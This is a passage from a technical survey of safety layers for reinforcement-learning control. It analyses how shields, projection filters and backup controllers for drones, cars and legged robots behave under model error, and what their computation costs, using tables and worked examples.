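| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.933 / 0.978 |
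| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

RecReg earned more reward than ProbShield on all four tasks. ProbShield can in theory reach the best reward within the risk limit, but its policy has to choose a risk for every possible next state as well as an action, which makes learning harder. Each method missed the requirement once, by no more than the reported spread.

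The strength of RecReg's guarantee depends on what the user knows about the world. With exact transition probabilities, it holds from the first step of training. If the method has to estimate them by counting, the proof requires a number of visits to every pair of state and action on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which any danger shows itself, $\epsilon'$ the permitted error, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ here the chance that the estimate is wrong. For a world with 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an error of 0.01, this comes to about 100 million visits per pair, even before the logarithm. The agents did well with far less data than such a worst-case bound demands, but then the bound no longer vouches for their safety. A third version learns the risk directly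 without any model, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

Tables of this kind can't represent a robot with continuous states. For such systems, Goodall and Belardinelli built a shield that predicts motion with Gaussian processes, and they tested it against CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO.

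## Violations when the model behind the safety layer is wrong

A safety layer can guarantee zero violations because each verified action leads to a state that also has a verified action. This guarantee holds only while the real system stays within the error bounds of the verifier's model. After a single step outside those bounds, the system may be in a state with no verified action, and the proof no longer applies. The amount of damage depends partly on which action the layer chose, so it also differs between masking, projection and replacement.

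### One step with an error bound that is too small

Take a system with a single state variable that must stay between −1 and 1. Its next state is

$$x' = x + u + w,$$

where the action $u$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$ and $w$ is a disturbance. The verifier assumes that $w$ never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, but in reality it is spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. At $x = 0.8$, the verifier accepts every action up to 0.1, because $0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1$. The policy proposes 0.5, which is unsafe.

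| Layer | Executed action | Chance of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.1 | 30% |
| Random verified action | anywhere from −1 to 0.1 | about 2% |
| Masking by rescaling | −0.175 | 0% |
| Fail-safe controller that steers to 0 | −0.8 | 0% |

Projection targets 0.9, so the 30% of disturbances that exceed 0.1 break the limit. A random verified action can break the limit only if it falls between −0.05 and 0.1. That happens 14% of the time, and the risk within that range averages 15%. If the policy proposes 0.5 at every step, projection targets 0.9 each time, and the chance of at least one violation in ten steps is 97%.

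Projection uses the whole error allowance, so it has no margin if that allowance is too small. The other rules happen to keep a margin, but they can lose it. The mask would turn a proposal of 1 into 0.1, the same action as projection, and any proposal above about 0.73 carries some risk. Random replacement does well here because the verified set extends far from the limit. If a weak motor could only reach actions between 0.05 and 0.1, random replacement would be nearly as risky as projection.

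Widening the assumed disturbance bound to 0.25 prevents violations under projection, because the verifier then accepts actions only up to −0.05. But the system can aim only for 0.75 instead of 0.9, which lowers its reward if it earns more the closer it gets to the limit. If the assumed bound exceeded 1, the verifier would find no safe state, because even an action that steers straight to the middle could end outside the limits.

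### Choosing the safest action instead of the closest

The safety layer in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute a safety value $V(x)$. This is the smallest margin to the constraints that the system would ever reach if the controller acted as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as its bound allows. The learning policy acts freely while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the layer executes the safest action, which is the one that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues concede that projection would in principle be enough, but they prefer the safest action because the model may be wrong. In the example, that action is −0.8, which leads back to the middle.

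They also proved that a partly wrong model can still be enough to keep the system safe. For each $\alpha \ge 0$, the states with $V \ge \alpha$ form a region, and these regions are nested, with larger $\alpha$ further in. The disturbance bound only has to be correct along a region's border to keep the system inside it. The system may therefore stay safe even if the bound fails at the edge of the computed safe set, as long as the bound holds along the border of some region further in and the safest action takes over in time.

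The layer decides when to take over by checking its disturbance bound during operation. A Gaussian process uses data from earlier flights to estimate the disturbance at each state and the uncertainty of that estimate. The bound is an interval that should contain the true disturbance with a chosen probability, such as 95%. As new measurements arrive, the layer recalculates this probability for the current state. If the measurements shift the expected disturbance by 1.5 standard deviations and leave the spread unchanged, the probability falls from 95% to 68%. When the probability drops below a set threshold, the layer applies the safest action, even if $V$ is still well above zero.

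This quick test checks only the current state, so it is a heuristic for avoiding unknown regions. A global probabilistic guarantee would require checking whole contours, which Fisac and colleagues found hard to do in real time.

The experiment used a small quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Its safety analysis covered only altitude and vertical speed. During one flight, a fan created a disturbance the drone had never met. The drone withdrew from the disturbed region when the online test of the model was running, but hit the ground under the same robust safety policy without the test. This shows the value of checking the model in flight, though only in one scenario on one kind of vehicle. It doesn't show whether choosing the safest action works better than projection, because no projection layer was tested on the same path.

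### Simulations that cannot contradict the model

Many published zero-violation results come from experiments in which the safety layer's model could not be wrong. These include the Munich benchmark, the tests of the rollout filter in Safety Gymnasium and the tests of the shield in MiniGridSafe.

A few studies included a model error, although they were usually not designed to test its effect: the energy study by Ceusters and colleagues, the AutoSafe experiments and the Toronto group's flights with a real drone. The disturbance tests in safe-control-gym ran without a safety filter.

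None of these studies compared masking, projection and replacement under a wrong model. The case against projection under model mismatch therefore rests on arithmetic like the example above, Fisac and colleagues' argument, and the Munich observation that projected actions leave a drone with fewer verified actions.

### A shield that learns its model during training

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, dropped the assumption that the model is known beforehand. Their shield starts with a simple linear backup controller and a small invariant set around a balanced position. It uses Gaussian processes to learn the rest of the dynamics from data the agent collects.

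To check a proposed action, the shield predicts what happens if the agent takes it and the backup controller then acts for up to $N$ steps. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability and is larger where data are scarce. The shield accepts the action if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts, so this is a form of fail-safe replacement.

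The researchers compared the shield with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and two model-predictive shields, MPS and its extension DMPS, on ten tasks with five seeds each. MPS and DMPS also check whether a backup controller could recover, but they need an exact model. The table gives mean returns at the end of training for five of the tasks. All three shields had no unsafe episodes by then. The share of unsafe episodes for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is in brackets.

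| Task | Learned-model shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (2.0%) | 171.0 (18.9%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.5%) | 73.2 (11.6%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (6.1%) | 34.2 (100%) |
| Road with speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (2.6%) | 22.9 (100%) |
| Hopper | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1005 (2.4%) | 624 (100%) |

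Enforcing safety removed most of the reward on the cart-pole task but did not reduce it on the road task, where PPO-Lagrangian broke the speed limit in every episode without earning more. An agent with a positive cost budget can break the limit in every episode and still satisfy its constraint, so the 100% violation rates partly reflect a goal other than avoiding every violation.

Goodall and Belardinelli count seven tasks on which their shield had the highest return among the methods that were always safe. Two of the seven are ties, including Hopper, where the shield intervened at every step. The score of 1,000 there is the bonus for staying upright through 1,000 steps, and the backup controller earned all of it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends on the backup controller and the size of the verified set.

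The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian processes are already well calibrated. Early in training they were not, and the shielded agent violated constraints until the calibration improved. A user who needs safety from the first step would have to collect enough data beforehand by some other safe method.

The proof also assumes that the predicted states follow a normal distribution. The researchers tested this with 5,000 samples per step, and on the obstacle courses the states failed the skewness test at every step from the twelfth onwards. They consider the deviations mostly negligible, and a test with that many samples does detect small deviations. The theoretical safety levels they list, such as 0.98 for a 200-step cart-pole episode, match a risk of 0.0001 per step, but the caption gives 0.00001.

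The comparison was uneven, as the researchers point out. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were given no information about the system, while the shield received a backup controller and an invariant set. MPS and DMPS received the exact equations, and the researchers removed all disturbances and sensor noise from their runs. MPS and DMPS therefore had zero violations in simulations where the model was exactly right. Of the three shields, only the learned-model shield was tested with model error, and only it had reported violations during training.

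### Gravity, mass and friction that change between episodes

An accurate model can also become wrong when a robot carries a new load or the floor is wet. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues simulated this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) by drawing new values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction in each episode and hiding them from the agent.

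Their shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several neural networks that they trained in advance. While the robot moves, a least-squares fit to its recent steps adjusts the weights, so the prediction adapts without any retraining. When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each a score, which in the simplest case is

$$\text{predicted distance to the hazard} - 2\,\Gamma.$$

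The margin $\Gamma$ comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound for the next one. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, $\Gamma$ is the 98th smallest error. If the predicted distance is 0.12 and $\Gamma$ is 0.05, the score is 0.02 and the action passes. If a change in friction makes the predictions worse and $\Gamma$ grows to 0.08, the same action scores −0.04 and fails. If any actions pass, the shield picks one of the best-scoring ones at random. If none pass, it executes the one with the highest score.

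No verifier is involved, so this is not a safety layer in the strict sense. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of violating steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps in which the shield finds no safe action. Even if it always finds one, a $\delta$ of 2% allows an average of 20 violating steps in an episode of 1,000. The theorem puts no limit on $\bar\epsilon$ except that it lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is 100%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee $\bar\epsilon = 0$ without complete knowledge of the dynamics.

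The experiments compared the method with six others, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and a version of Saute, on four kinds of task with two simulated robots. Every method had a cost limit of zero and was run with three seeds. The six other methods received the true hidden values as an input, while the adaptive agents had to infer them. The five hidden values ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The test used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles.

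The results plot return against the share of steps with violations. In training, PPO-Lagrangian tended to earn high returns with many violations, while CPO and Saute kept violations low but often learned poor policies. The adaptive shield, combined with an extra training term that steers the policy away from costly actions, earned competitive returns with consistently lower violation rates than the baselines. This also held in the harder test, where the shield alone was fairly stable too, probably because keeping a distance from obstacles works whatever the friction is.

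Violations became rarer but did not disappear. The shield also depends on networks fitted to 1,000 episodes that a trained PPO policy had already collected. On a real robot, someone would have to collect these data without the shield.

### A learned safety critic for a walking robot

For legged robots, the equations of motion are complicated and a stumble may cause a fall only several steps later. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a group of neural networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will still be upright after the next $H$ steps. The shield then corrects the policy's action $u_0$ in a single calculation:

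$$u = u_0 + \frac{\max(0,\ c - a^\top u_0)}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\,a.$$

The vector $a$ is the direction in which the predicted safety rises fastest, and $c$ is the level that $a^\top u$ should reach. This is a projection onto one linear constraint, softened by the networks' disagreement $\sigma$. With $\lVert a\rVert = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the shield makes the full correction when the networks agree perfectly and half of it when $\sigma = 1$.

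Uncertainty thus weakens the correction, whereas in the framework of Fisac and colleagues it triggers the safest action. Ju and colleagues compensate by giving weight to the most pessimistic of the networks' predictions when combining them, so disagreement also lowers the estimated safety and makes the shield act sooner.

They tried two ways to predict the effect of an action. One calculates it with the simulator's equations, and they warn that a mismatch between those equations and the real robot can make the direction of corrections inconsistent. The other learns it from observed steps, including steps under randomised physics. They used the learned method in the tests of the critic because it generalised better.

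Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with either action noise or sudden pushes. The baselines were PPO with randomised training conditions, and the same PPO policy with a neural control barrier function that has a one-step horizon. Under action noise, the success rate of plain PPO collapsed even when the noise was rare. The barrier function helped, but the new shield had the highest success rate in all four settings, with the clearest advantage at moderate to high noise. The shield worked best with a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second. At 50 steps, the critic became too conservative and sometimes lowered the success rate.

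These tests measured mismatch directly, since the test conditions deliberately differed from the training conditions. The results support looking further ahead, but they provide little evidence about verified layers, because none of the three methods has a verifier and all of them sometimes failed.

### A humanoid whose mass differs from its model

The clearest measurement of model error comes from *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, in which Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) tested a projection based on control barrier functions on a real Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, as it walked. The manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the robot's weight. The researchers corrected part of the error by hand and used a disturbance observer to compensate for some of the rest. The observer compares the robot's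 measured motion with the predicted motion, attributes the difference to an unknown force and adds that force to the model.

The walking policy was trained with constraint terminations, a heuristic method in which violating a limit may end the episode and cut off further reward. The researchers tested the policy with and without the filter, for about a minute each. One version of the filter minimizes changes to the policy's torques, and the other minimizes changes to the resulting accelerations. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

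| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, closest torques | Filter, closest accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the better version. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, the policy alone had 3.14 violations per second and both filters had none.

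Nearly all of the improvement on the real robot was in torque violations. The filter sets the torque command, so it can respect a torque limit however wrong its model of the body is, and clipping the command would do the same. A joint's speed depends on how the body responds, and the filter barely helped there. One version of the filter had fewer speed violations than the unfiltered policy, and the other had more. The policy was trained without speed limits, so the table is not a fair test of how well constraint terminations could have reduced speed violations.

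The filter's own mathematics predicts such leaks. Let $h$ be the gap between a joint's speed and its limit. The filter enforces $\dot h \ge -\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the joint may approach the limit. If the model error changes the joint's acceleration by up to $\bar\delta$, only

$$\dot h \ge -\lambda h - \bar\delta$$

holds in reality. The right-hand side reaches zero at $h = -\bar\delta/\lambda$, so a joint that starts within its limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$. With an error of 5 radians per second squared and $\lambda = 10$ per second, that is 0.5 radians per second. Such a bound is weaker than a guarantee of zero violations, but it tells an engineer how large a margin to leave if the model error is known. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining error comes from the observer, which reacts with a delay when a foot hits the ground.

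The filter covers joint limits and collisions between body parts, but not balance. In 200 simulated trials at high walking speed, every run with the policy alone ended in a joint limit violation or a collision, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, the robot broke no limits and fell over after 2.96 or 3.10 seconds. On uneven ground, the optimisation problem sometimes had no solution, and a fallback without a guarantee took over.

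On a seven-joint robot arm, the same filter eliminated violations. From an unfamiliar starting pose, the unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, and the filtered one did not. A fixed arm has no foot impacts and is much easier to model.

### Monitors that notice a wrong model

Since no bound is certain to hold, a second safeguard is to check the model while the system runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a computer-checked proof that a controller keeps a modelled system safe, and derives two monitors from it. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action, which is the usual safety function, while the model monitor checks afterwards whether the system moved as the model allows. For example,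 if a car's model predicts a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a tenth of a second of full braking must reduce the car's speed by 0.5 metres per second. If the speed drops by only 0.3, the model monitor reports a violation.

In the 2018 method, the agent then stops pursuing its task and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. It is not guaranteed to succeed.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a list of candidates, each with its own proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it deletes a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. If the candidates for the car assume braking at 3, 5 or 7 metres per second squared, an agent travelling at 20 metres per second must first keep a distance of 67 metres, the stopping distance with the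 weakest brakes. Once it has braked and observed a deceleration of 5, only one candidate is left and 40 metres are enough. A variant of the algorithm prioritises safe actions that help tell the candidates apart.

The agent provably never takes an unsafe action if one candidate model is accurate. No observation can rule that model out, so it stays on the list and the actions it predicts to be unsafe are always blocked. In a simulated cruise control task with an unknown error in the acceleration, the new method had no crashes during 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. The new method also earned more reward.

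The newer method's list of candidate models included the true one, so this experiment measured the effect of model mismatch only for the older method. If every candidate is wrong, observations may eliminate them all. In Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm, an empty list would allow every action, so an engineer would have to add a fail-safe controller for this case.

A monitor also detects an error only after it has occurred. In the one-dimensional example, a model monitor reports every disturbance larger than 0.1. If projection has brought the system to the edge of the verified set, an upward disturbance this large exceeds the limit at the moment it is reported. Further inside the set, the same disturbance is harmless but still shows that the bound is wrong, and the chance of ten steps passing without a report is about 0.01%. Monitoring therefore works best when the error occurs everywhere,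 and is much weaker when it occurs only near the limit, like the turbulence a drone meets close to the ground.

### Testing the model against recorded data

Engineers can also test the model before they rely on it. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as reachset conformant if, for every starting state and input sequence, the set of outputs it allows at each time step contains all the outputs that the real system can produce. This condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety proof from the model to the system. The sets computed by the verifier must also contain those computed in the conformance test, since otherwise a measurement that fitted the model in the test might fall outside the set used in the proof.

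In the one-dimensional example, an engineer can test the assumed bound by recording a series of steps, calculating $w = x' - x - u$ for each and widening the bound until it contains every value. With the true disturbance, a few dozen steps would show that the bound of 0.1 is wrong and give one close to 0.25. For real systems, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) lists methods that do the same for linear, nonlinear and hybrid models, including some that update the bounds as new data arrive. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), proving safety then only requires checking that the model's reachable sets never overlap the unsafe region.

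A finite number of recordings can disprove conformance but never prove it, so some methods bound the probability that new data will fall outside the model. In the simplest case, the error bound is the largest of $n$ recorded errors. If the next error comes from the same source, the chance that it exceeds this bound is $1/(n+1)$. After 1,000 recorded steps that is about 0.1% per step, or about one expected error beyond the bound over the next 1,000 steps, which take 20 seconds for a controller that decides 50 times a second. Most such errors will be harmless, because the system is rarely at the edge of its verified set unless a policy behind a projection layer keeps it there.

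This calculation also requires that conditions stay the same. A model fitted to recordings of the quadrotor from before the fan was switched on would have passed the test without accounting for the fan's wind.

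## Computation time of checking and correcting actions

A safety layer has to find a verified action before the system needs the next one, which means within 20 milliseconds at 50 decisions a second. Engineers can do much of the work offline by preparing the safety function before the system starts, when hours or even days of computation are acceptable. The safety layer then only has to check each proposed action online and correct it if it fails.

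### Preparing the safety function

The three main ways to prepare a safety function become computationally demanding for different reasons. For Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the reason is grid size. With 100 grid points per state variable, a pendulum, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 values, and a system with six needs a trillion, or about 8 terabytes. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables, somewhat below the usual estimate of six. During operation, the safety layer only looks up values in the finished table.

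Invariant sets with a simple shape avoid the grid. The Munich benchmark used zonotopes, which consist of a centre and a few generators (the arrows from the earlier hexagon example). To check an action, the layer computes a zonotope of all possible next states, with centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$, and tests whether

$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \le q.$$

Each row of $C$ and $q$ describes one half-space, corresponding to one flat side of the invariant set, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The test takes only a few matrix multiplications, but it requires first converting the invariant set from generators into half-spaces. A zonotope with $p$ generators in $n$ dimensions can have up to $2\binom{p}{n-1}$ sides. The table compares this maximum, for three generators per state variable, with the size of the Hamilton–Jacobi grid.

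| State variables | Grid points, 100 per variable | Half-spaces, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 12 |
| 4 | 100 million | 440 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 17,136 |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | 28.6 million |

The conversion was feasible for the six-variable quadrotor, but Krasowski and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for larger systems. They plan to develop versions of their layers that work with the generators directly.

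The computation time of model checking grows with the number of discrete states. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent alone has 100 possible states. Adding one moving opponent makes 10,000, and adding three makes 100 million. Computation time also grows exponentially with the length of the logical formula that expresses the safety rule.

A backup policy removes most of the offline work, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield with learned dynamics. The engineer proves only that a small set of states around a resting position is invariant, and a state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup controller reaches this set without breaking a constraint. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained such a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 40 minutes on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. A badly trained backup policy shrinks the safe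 set but does not make it unsafe, because the layer simulates the policy before relying on it. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are exactly right.

Another test used a vehicle with three state variables, where Hamilton–Jacobi reachability still works. At 5 metres per second, the backup policy could recover from 98% of the states that this exact method classed as safe. However, the layer has to simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step.

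### Checking one action or all of them

The discrete pendulum agents in the Munich benchmark chose among 21 torques. Suppose five of these pass the safety check in some state and the policy proposes one of the other sixteen. Fail-safe replacement checks only the proposed torque, since the fail-safe controller's action is safe by design. Drawing random torques until one passes takes 4.2 more checks on average. Masking checks all 21 torques at every step, even when the policy would have chosen a safe one.

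Masking time is proportional to the number of actions, which grows exponentially with the number of action components. A quadrotor with four motors and 21 thrust levels per motor has 194,481 possible actions. If one check takes 10 microseconds, checking them all takes 1.9 seconds, almost a hundred times the 20 milliseconds available. Parallel hardware shortens this because the checks are independent. In a small finite model, the layer can look up the whole mask in a table. Continuous masks need no list of actions, and most of their running time goes into computing the safe set.

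### Why projection needs a solver

With a single linear constraint $g^\top a \ge b$, projection needs no solver either. If the proposal $a$ violates the constraint, the closest safe action is

$$\tilde a = a + \frac{b - g^\top a}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

With several constraints, this formula can fail. In the hexagon example, the components must lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and differ by at most 0.4. The proposed action $(0.9, -0.3)$ breaks both $a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_1 - a_2 \le 0.4$. Correcting only the first violation gives $(0.4, -0.3)$, which still breaks the second constraint, and correcting only the second gives $(0.5, 0.1)$, which still breaks the first. The closest safe action is the corner $(0.4, 0)$, where both constraints hold with equality.

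The difficulty is finding which constraints hold with equality at the solution. There are 22 combinations to consider with six constraints and two action components, and about six million with 110 constraints and four components.

The larger case is the quadrotor of Yun and colleagues, which must stay below a ceiling. Of its constraints, 101 apply to points along the simulated backup manoeuvre, one requires the manoeuvre to end in the small invariant set, and eight are the limits of the four inputs. A solver doesn't try all the combinations. It improves an estimate in a series of iterations, each of which takes work of the order of

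$$M m^2 + m^3$$

for $M$ constraints and $m$ action components, or 1,824 operations here. When the researchers added two walls, the number of constraints rose to 312 and the work per iteration to 5,056, or 2.8 times as much.

The measured time per decision rose by only a third, from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds on the V100, probably because much of the time goes into simulating the backup manoeuvre and calculating how it depends on the current state. This takes around 100,000 operations whatever the number of constraints. Both times are far below 20 milliseconds, but the V100 is a data-centre processor that a small drone can't carry.

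A predictive safety filter solves a larger problem because every future action is a variable. For a cart-pole with limits on position, angle and force, a 20-step plan has 20 variables and 120 constraints, plus those of the terminal set. For a quadrotor with four thrusts, a 20-step plan has 80 variables. The size of these problems helps explain why the Toronto group's training steps took about five times as long with the filter.

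These are all quadratic programs, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Other kinds of constraints can be much harder. Krasowski and colleagues describe a projection method for drones and cars in which the solver must also make discrete choices and satisfy polynomial constraints.

### What a cheaper correction costs in performance

Yun and colleagues compared safety layers of very different complexity on their quadrotor, which had to fly a vertical loop whose top lies half a metre above the ceiling. Every layer in the table kept the quadrotor below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes.

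| Layer | Correction | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Single-constraint formula, then clipping | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | Replacement by a recovery policy | 1.99 m |
| Backup barrier function, hand-designed backup | Projection, 110 constraints | 1.34 m |
| Backup barrier function, learned backup | Projection, 110 constraints | 0.59 m |

The single-constraint formula performed worst because its barrier condition contains only the thrust, so the layer could not use the drone's rotation to stay safe. The shielded policy trained without its layer, while the other three trained with theirs, so its higher error doesn't show that replacement is worse than projection. Heuristic methods add no computing time during operation, but they were much less safe here. An agent with a Lagrangian penalty stayed below the ceiling in 59% of episodes, and a CPO agent did so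 in 70%.

Training through the projection took 12.75 hours. An engineer could save most of this time by training an unconstrained policy and adding the projection afterwards. One policy made this way also never crossed the ceiling, but its speed error was 1.12 metres per second, compared with 0.63 for the policy trained through the projection.

### Three backup filters on the same tasks

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measures the computing time of three safety layers that use the same backup policy. All three protected conventional controllers, so the study provides no evidence about learning.

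- The backup barrier function is a projection like that of Yun and colleagues.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the main controller for one update interval, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path is safe, the main controller acts. Otherwise the backup policy does.
- Gatekeeper runs the same simulation for many switching times and picks the longest safe one. The main controller acts as long as some switching time after the present is safe.

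Shielding and gatekeeper are both forms of fail-safe replacement. Kim and colleagues prove that in any state where shielding would let the main controller act, gatekeeper would too, because the switching times gatekeeper tries include the only one shielding tries.

In the first task, a robot had to cross a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. In the second task, a car drove along a motorway with another vehicle in the next lane. The safety layers had 100 milliseconds per decision in the corridor and 50 on the motorway. The results are averages of five trials.

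| Layer | Corridor: time | Corridor: main controller active | Motorway: time | Motorway: main controller active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 10.33 ms | 28.8% | 27.90 ms | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 1.31 ms | 55.3% | 2.64 ms | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 10.86 ms | 87.5% | 3.63 ms | 100% |
| Gatekeeper, parallel | 1.30 ms | 87.5% | 2.97 ms | 100% |

Projection took 8 to 11 times as long as shielding. Gatekeeper was slow in the corridor because it tried up to 100 switching times, starting with the longest. On the motorway, the longest always passed, so the search ended after one simulation and running the simulations in parallel saved little time.

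Only gatekeeper got the robot through the corridor. The other two layers sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, because they required the backup manoeuvre to be safe immediately or one update later. Gatekeeper let the robot leave the pocket when a later return would still be safe. This requires predicting the obstacle's movement up to 22 seconds ahead, which is easy in a simulation but much harder with people or other drivers.

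All of these times fit within the update intervals, but they are averages, and a controller must also meet its deadline at the slowest step. Kim and colleagues do not report the longest times or the hardware.

### Ways to reduce the cost of projection

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) aimed to anticipate the correction by starting each round of training from the corrected behaviour instead of the unsafe proposals. The direct way is to add all earlier corrections to the new policy's output, but in the hundredth round this would mean storing 99 old networks and solving 99 old quadratic programs at every step.

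Cheng and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the sum of the earlier corrections, so each step needs two networks and one quadratic program. Errors in the second network don't affect safety, because the quadratic program still corrects the combined action, but they do invalidate a proven limit on how much reward a training round can lose. On a pendulum whose model overstated mass and length by 40%, the remaining corrections had dropped to zero by the end of training. Krasowski and colleagues note that no optimisation is needed when the combined action is already safe. Cheng's published algorithm still solves the program at every step, so a quick safety check beforehand would save time.

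Another approach is to split the constraints into parts that are easy to project onto. *Pinet* (2025) does this in a differentiable projection layer. For the hexagon, adding a variable $d = a_1 - a_2$ splits the constraints into a plane, where this equation holds, and a box, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $d$ all lie between −0.4 and 0.4. Projecting onto the plane takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box is clipping. A solver that combines these two operations repeatedly can reach the closest point of the hexagon. These operations run well on graphics processors. This matters most in training, where a projection inside the policy made the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues take 3 to 12 times as long.

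In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced the predictive filter's quadratic program with a small learned one that has four variables and 30 constraints. They trained its constraints with PPO, using penalties for violations and for unnecessary changes. The filter computes each action in a fixed number of solver iterations, about ten, so the computing time is the same at every step.

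On the cart-pole, the learned filter needed 59,900 arithmetic operations per step, while the predictive filter needed 2.17 million. A processor that performs a billion operations per second would take 0.06 milliseconds per step for the learned filter and 2.2 milliseconds for the predictive one. These times are calculated from the operation counts, not measured.

The filters corrected a conventional controller with added noise. At the highest noise level, the learned filter had no violations in 100 episodes, while an ordinary neural network trained as a filter had violations in 10% of steps when balancing the pole. With little noise, the predictive filter changed the actions less than the learned one.

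Yin and colleagues also derive a test that can prove the learned filter safe after training. The test requires a linear system with known equations, although the filter learns without a model. The simulated cart-pole is nonlinear, so the filter's lack of safety violations there is an empirical result. The test also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, which would use up some of the time the filter saves.

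### When the solver finds no solution

At the highest noise level, the predictive filter in this comparison failed completely because its solver reported that the problem had no solution. It also failed on a double integrator, a simple linear system that its model presumably matched exactly. With an exact model and an invariant terminal set, the problem always has a solution, whatever action is proposed, because the filter can continue the previous plan and add one more action inside the terminal set. The failure therefore suggests a numerical problem or a terminal set that was not invariant. The filter by Wabersich and Zeilinger would have followed the rest of its last valid plan, so the comparison partly measures the effect of not having this fallback.

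Numerical problems are common because projection tends to bring the system to the edge of its safe set, where few safe actions are left. In the earlier example, when the car is exactly 40 metres from the wall, its stopping distance, the barrier condition requires full braking at 5 metres per second squared. If a measurement or rounding error makes the car appear one millimetre closer, the condition requires 5.000125 metres per second squared, which is more than the car can brake, so the quadratic program has no solution. Such errors were one reason Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection.

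Some designers change the problem so that it always has a solution. Cheng and colleagues allow the action to miss the barrier condition by an amount $\epsilon$, with a penalty factor of around $10^{12}$. Their condition requires $h$ to keep at least a share $1-\eta$ of its value at each step, minus $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ never exceeds a maximum $\epsilon_{\max}$, the system stays where

$$h \ge -\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\eta}.$$

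With $\eta = 0.1$ and a maximum of 0.01, $h$ can fall as low as −0.1, so violations are bounded in size but no longer ruled out. Clipping the corrected action to the actuator limits, as in the single-constraint layer that Yun and colleagues tested, gives no such bound in general.

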